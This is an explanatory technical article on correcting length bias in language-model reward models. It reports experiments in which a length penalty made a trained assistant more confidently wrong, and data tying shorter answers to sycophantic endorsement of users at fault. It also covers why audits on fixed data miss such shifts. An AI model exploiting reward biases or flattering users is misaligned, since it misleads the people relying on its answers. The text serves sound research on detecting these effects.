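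Huang and colleagues published a more elaborate method in 2025. It fits a curve that predicts an answer's score from its length, then subtracts that prediction from the score. Lamparth and colleagues tested it on the same five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three reward models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones.

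The relationship between length and score across different prompts can differ from the one among answers to the same prompt. Suppose answers to essay prompts average 500 words and score 5, while answers to simple questions average 100 words and score 1. A line fitted to all these answers rises by one point per 100 words. If an extra 100 words adds only 0.2 points among answers to the same prompt, subtracting the line turns that bonus into a penalty of 0.8 points per 100 words. Training and best-of-N sampling compare answers to the same prompt, so this penalty affects which answers the assistant gives.

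In the best-of-64 test on general prompts, selecting answers by the corrected scores instead of the original ones gave worse answers for two reward models and better answers for two others. The differences were small, at most 1.8 points from an even split. Lamparth and Fein had also developed the competing method that edits activations. The team used the curve-fitting method at its standard strength, so tuning might have improved its results.

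### How a correction moves a bias elsewhere

Even a correction that reduces the bias it targets can change other behaviour, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call "reward bias substitution". This happens because attributes of answers tend to occur together. For example, an answer that explains what is uncertain is usually longer than one that doesn't, so a length penalty also discourages expressions of doubt. Many reward models already score confident answers higher, so nothing in their reward counteracts the change.

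The paper's simplest mathematical case shows the size of the effect. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of attributes and that the attributes follow bell curves. If a correction removes a weight g on length, the average of another attribute changes by

−η × g × Cov(length, other attribute)

where Cov is the covariance between the two in the reference model's answers. If the two are unrelated, the other attribute stays the same. If longer answers express more doubt, the correction reduces doubt, and stronger optimisation reduces it further. The same formula applies to true quality, which falls if longer answers from the reference model tend to be better.

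#### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

The team tested this on Llama 3.2 3B using GRPO, with η at 50 and Skywork's Llama reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
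| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned after a user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The stronger penalty shortened the answers as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no damage. On open questions, however, the model made more mistakes, its stated confidence rose, and that confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. None of this happened without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

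This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that checking length would miss. It is weaker evidence that the training pressure shifted from length to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15 points (the 95% interval for final accuracy was 29% to 52%). The shorter answers may have hurt accuracy in some other way. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward for confidence became more important in training, and they tested only one assistant with one reward model.

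In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people describing a personal conflict, the answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Reddit users had judged all of these people to be at fault. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement. However, sycophancy did not clearly change in the reinforcement learning experiment, so a correlation of this kind doesn't always lead to displacement.

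#### Why different outcomes can look alike in an audit

Lamparth and colleagues proved that an audit on a fixed set of answers can't always show whether a correction has worked. They constructed four cases with the same reward, correction and audit data, and changed only the reference model. Length is unrelated to quality and to a second irrelevant attribute in the audit data, but it can be related to either in the reference models' answers. The table gives the results for η = g = 1.

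| Correlation of length with the second attribute | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the second attribute | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Displacement |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every test on the audit data gives the same result in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The cases differ only in the answers that the trained assistant writes. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to generate new answers with and without the correction and compare their quality and other attributes. Displacement includes any change in another irrelevant attribute, even a decrease, so the developer should also check whether the change is unwelcome.

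Tests that only rank answers also ignore the size of the score gaps, which affects training. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling η. When Fein and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction from Skywork's Llama model, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed almost unchanged, at 89.3%, but the average gap between good and bad answers fell from 20.2 points to 5.2. Training against the edited model at the same η would be much weaker, so an assistant might show less bias only because training had changed it less.

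Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None measured enough to show that a bias had been removed without being overcorrected or moving to another attribute. The corrections may still have worked. Twelve of the works found better answers after training but did not report enough other attributes to rule out that the bias had moved.

### Deciding what to do about a length bias

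Suppose a team finds that DPO has lengthened its assistant's answers from 290 to 385 tokens, lengths close to those in the MultiPref experiment.

The team first checks whether the extra length is a problem. It asks a random sample of users to judge 400 counterfactual pairs for ordinary questions and 400 for how-to guides. Users choose the longer version 35% of the time for ordinary questions and 60% for guides. A penalty on all long answers would make the guides worse, so the team corrects length only on ordinary questions.

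It still has its preference data, so it tries bias-adjusted DPO with one shared b. For guides it sets d to zero, which leaves their training unchanged. It also declares Markdown as a second attribute, because formatting often accompanies length. If it had only a finished reward model, it would try removing the length direction. If it had only the scores, it would start with a small penalty per token and check the penalty's effect among answers to the same prompt.

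Training gives b a value of 0.8 for length. The team also trains versions with b fixed at 0.4 and 1.2 to test whether a weaker or stronger correction works better. It then generates new answers with each version, has users compare 400 of them with the uncorrected assistant's answers, and asks each version 1,000 factual questions.

| b for length | Average tokens | Users who prefer it to the uncorrected version | Correct factual answers | Factual answers that are wrong and express no doubt |
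|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385 | – | 62% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 363 | 54% | 62% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 340 | 58% | 62% | 21% |
| 1.2 | 300 | 52% | 57% | 27% |

The team chooses 0.8. Its 58% preference rate has a 95% interval of about 53% to 63%, so users probably prefer this version, and its factual results have hardly changed. A setting of 1.2 makes the assistant less accurate and more often confidently wrong, though it would have looked best on length alone.

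Before release, the team also compares formatting, refusals and agreement with false claims in the corrected and uncorrected versions. It checks guides separately, because an average could hide damage to them. It doesn't use the reward model for these comparisons, because a model that favours long answers would give the corrected version lower scores. If the team later uses the same data or reward model to train an assistant from a different reference model, it must repeat these tests, because length may be related to different attributes in that model's answers.

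Comparing correction strengths also shows when to stop adjusting. If a weak correction improves the answers and a strong one makes them worse, the strong one has gone too far. If every strength makes them worse, length is probably correlated with something useful that the correction also removes. The team then needs new data, especially good short answers and poor long ones. A different training method is unlikely to make up for missing examples, since the robust reward models that Hahm and colleagues tested could not separate an attribute from quality when nearly all the good answers had it.

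New data are also the better choice if the audit finds several biases from the same source. Annotators whose preferences on length, bullets and tone differ from users' preferences probably also differ on attributes that nobody has tested, and the team can't declare an attribute it doesn't know about. Recruiting annotators who resemble the users would address both the known and unknown differences.
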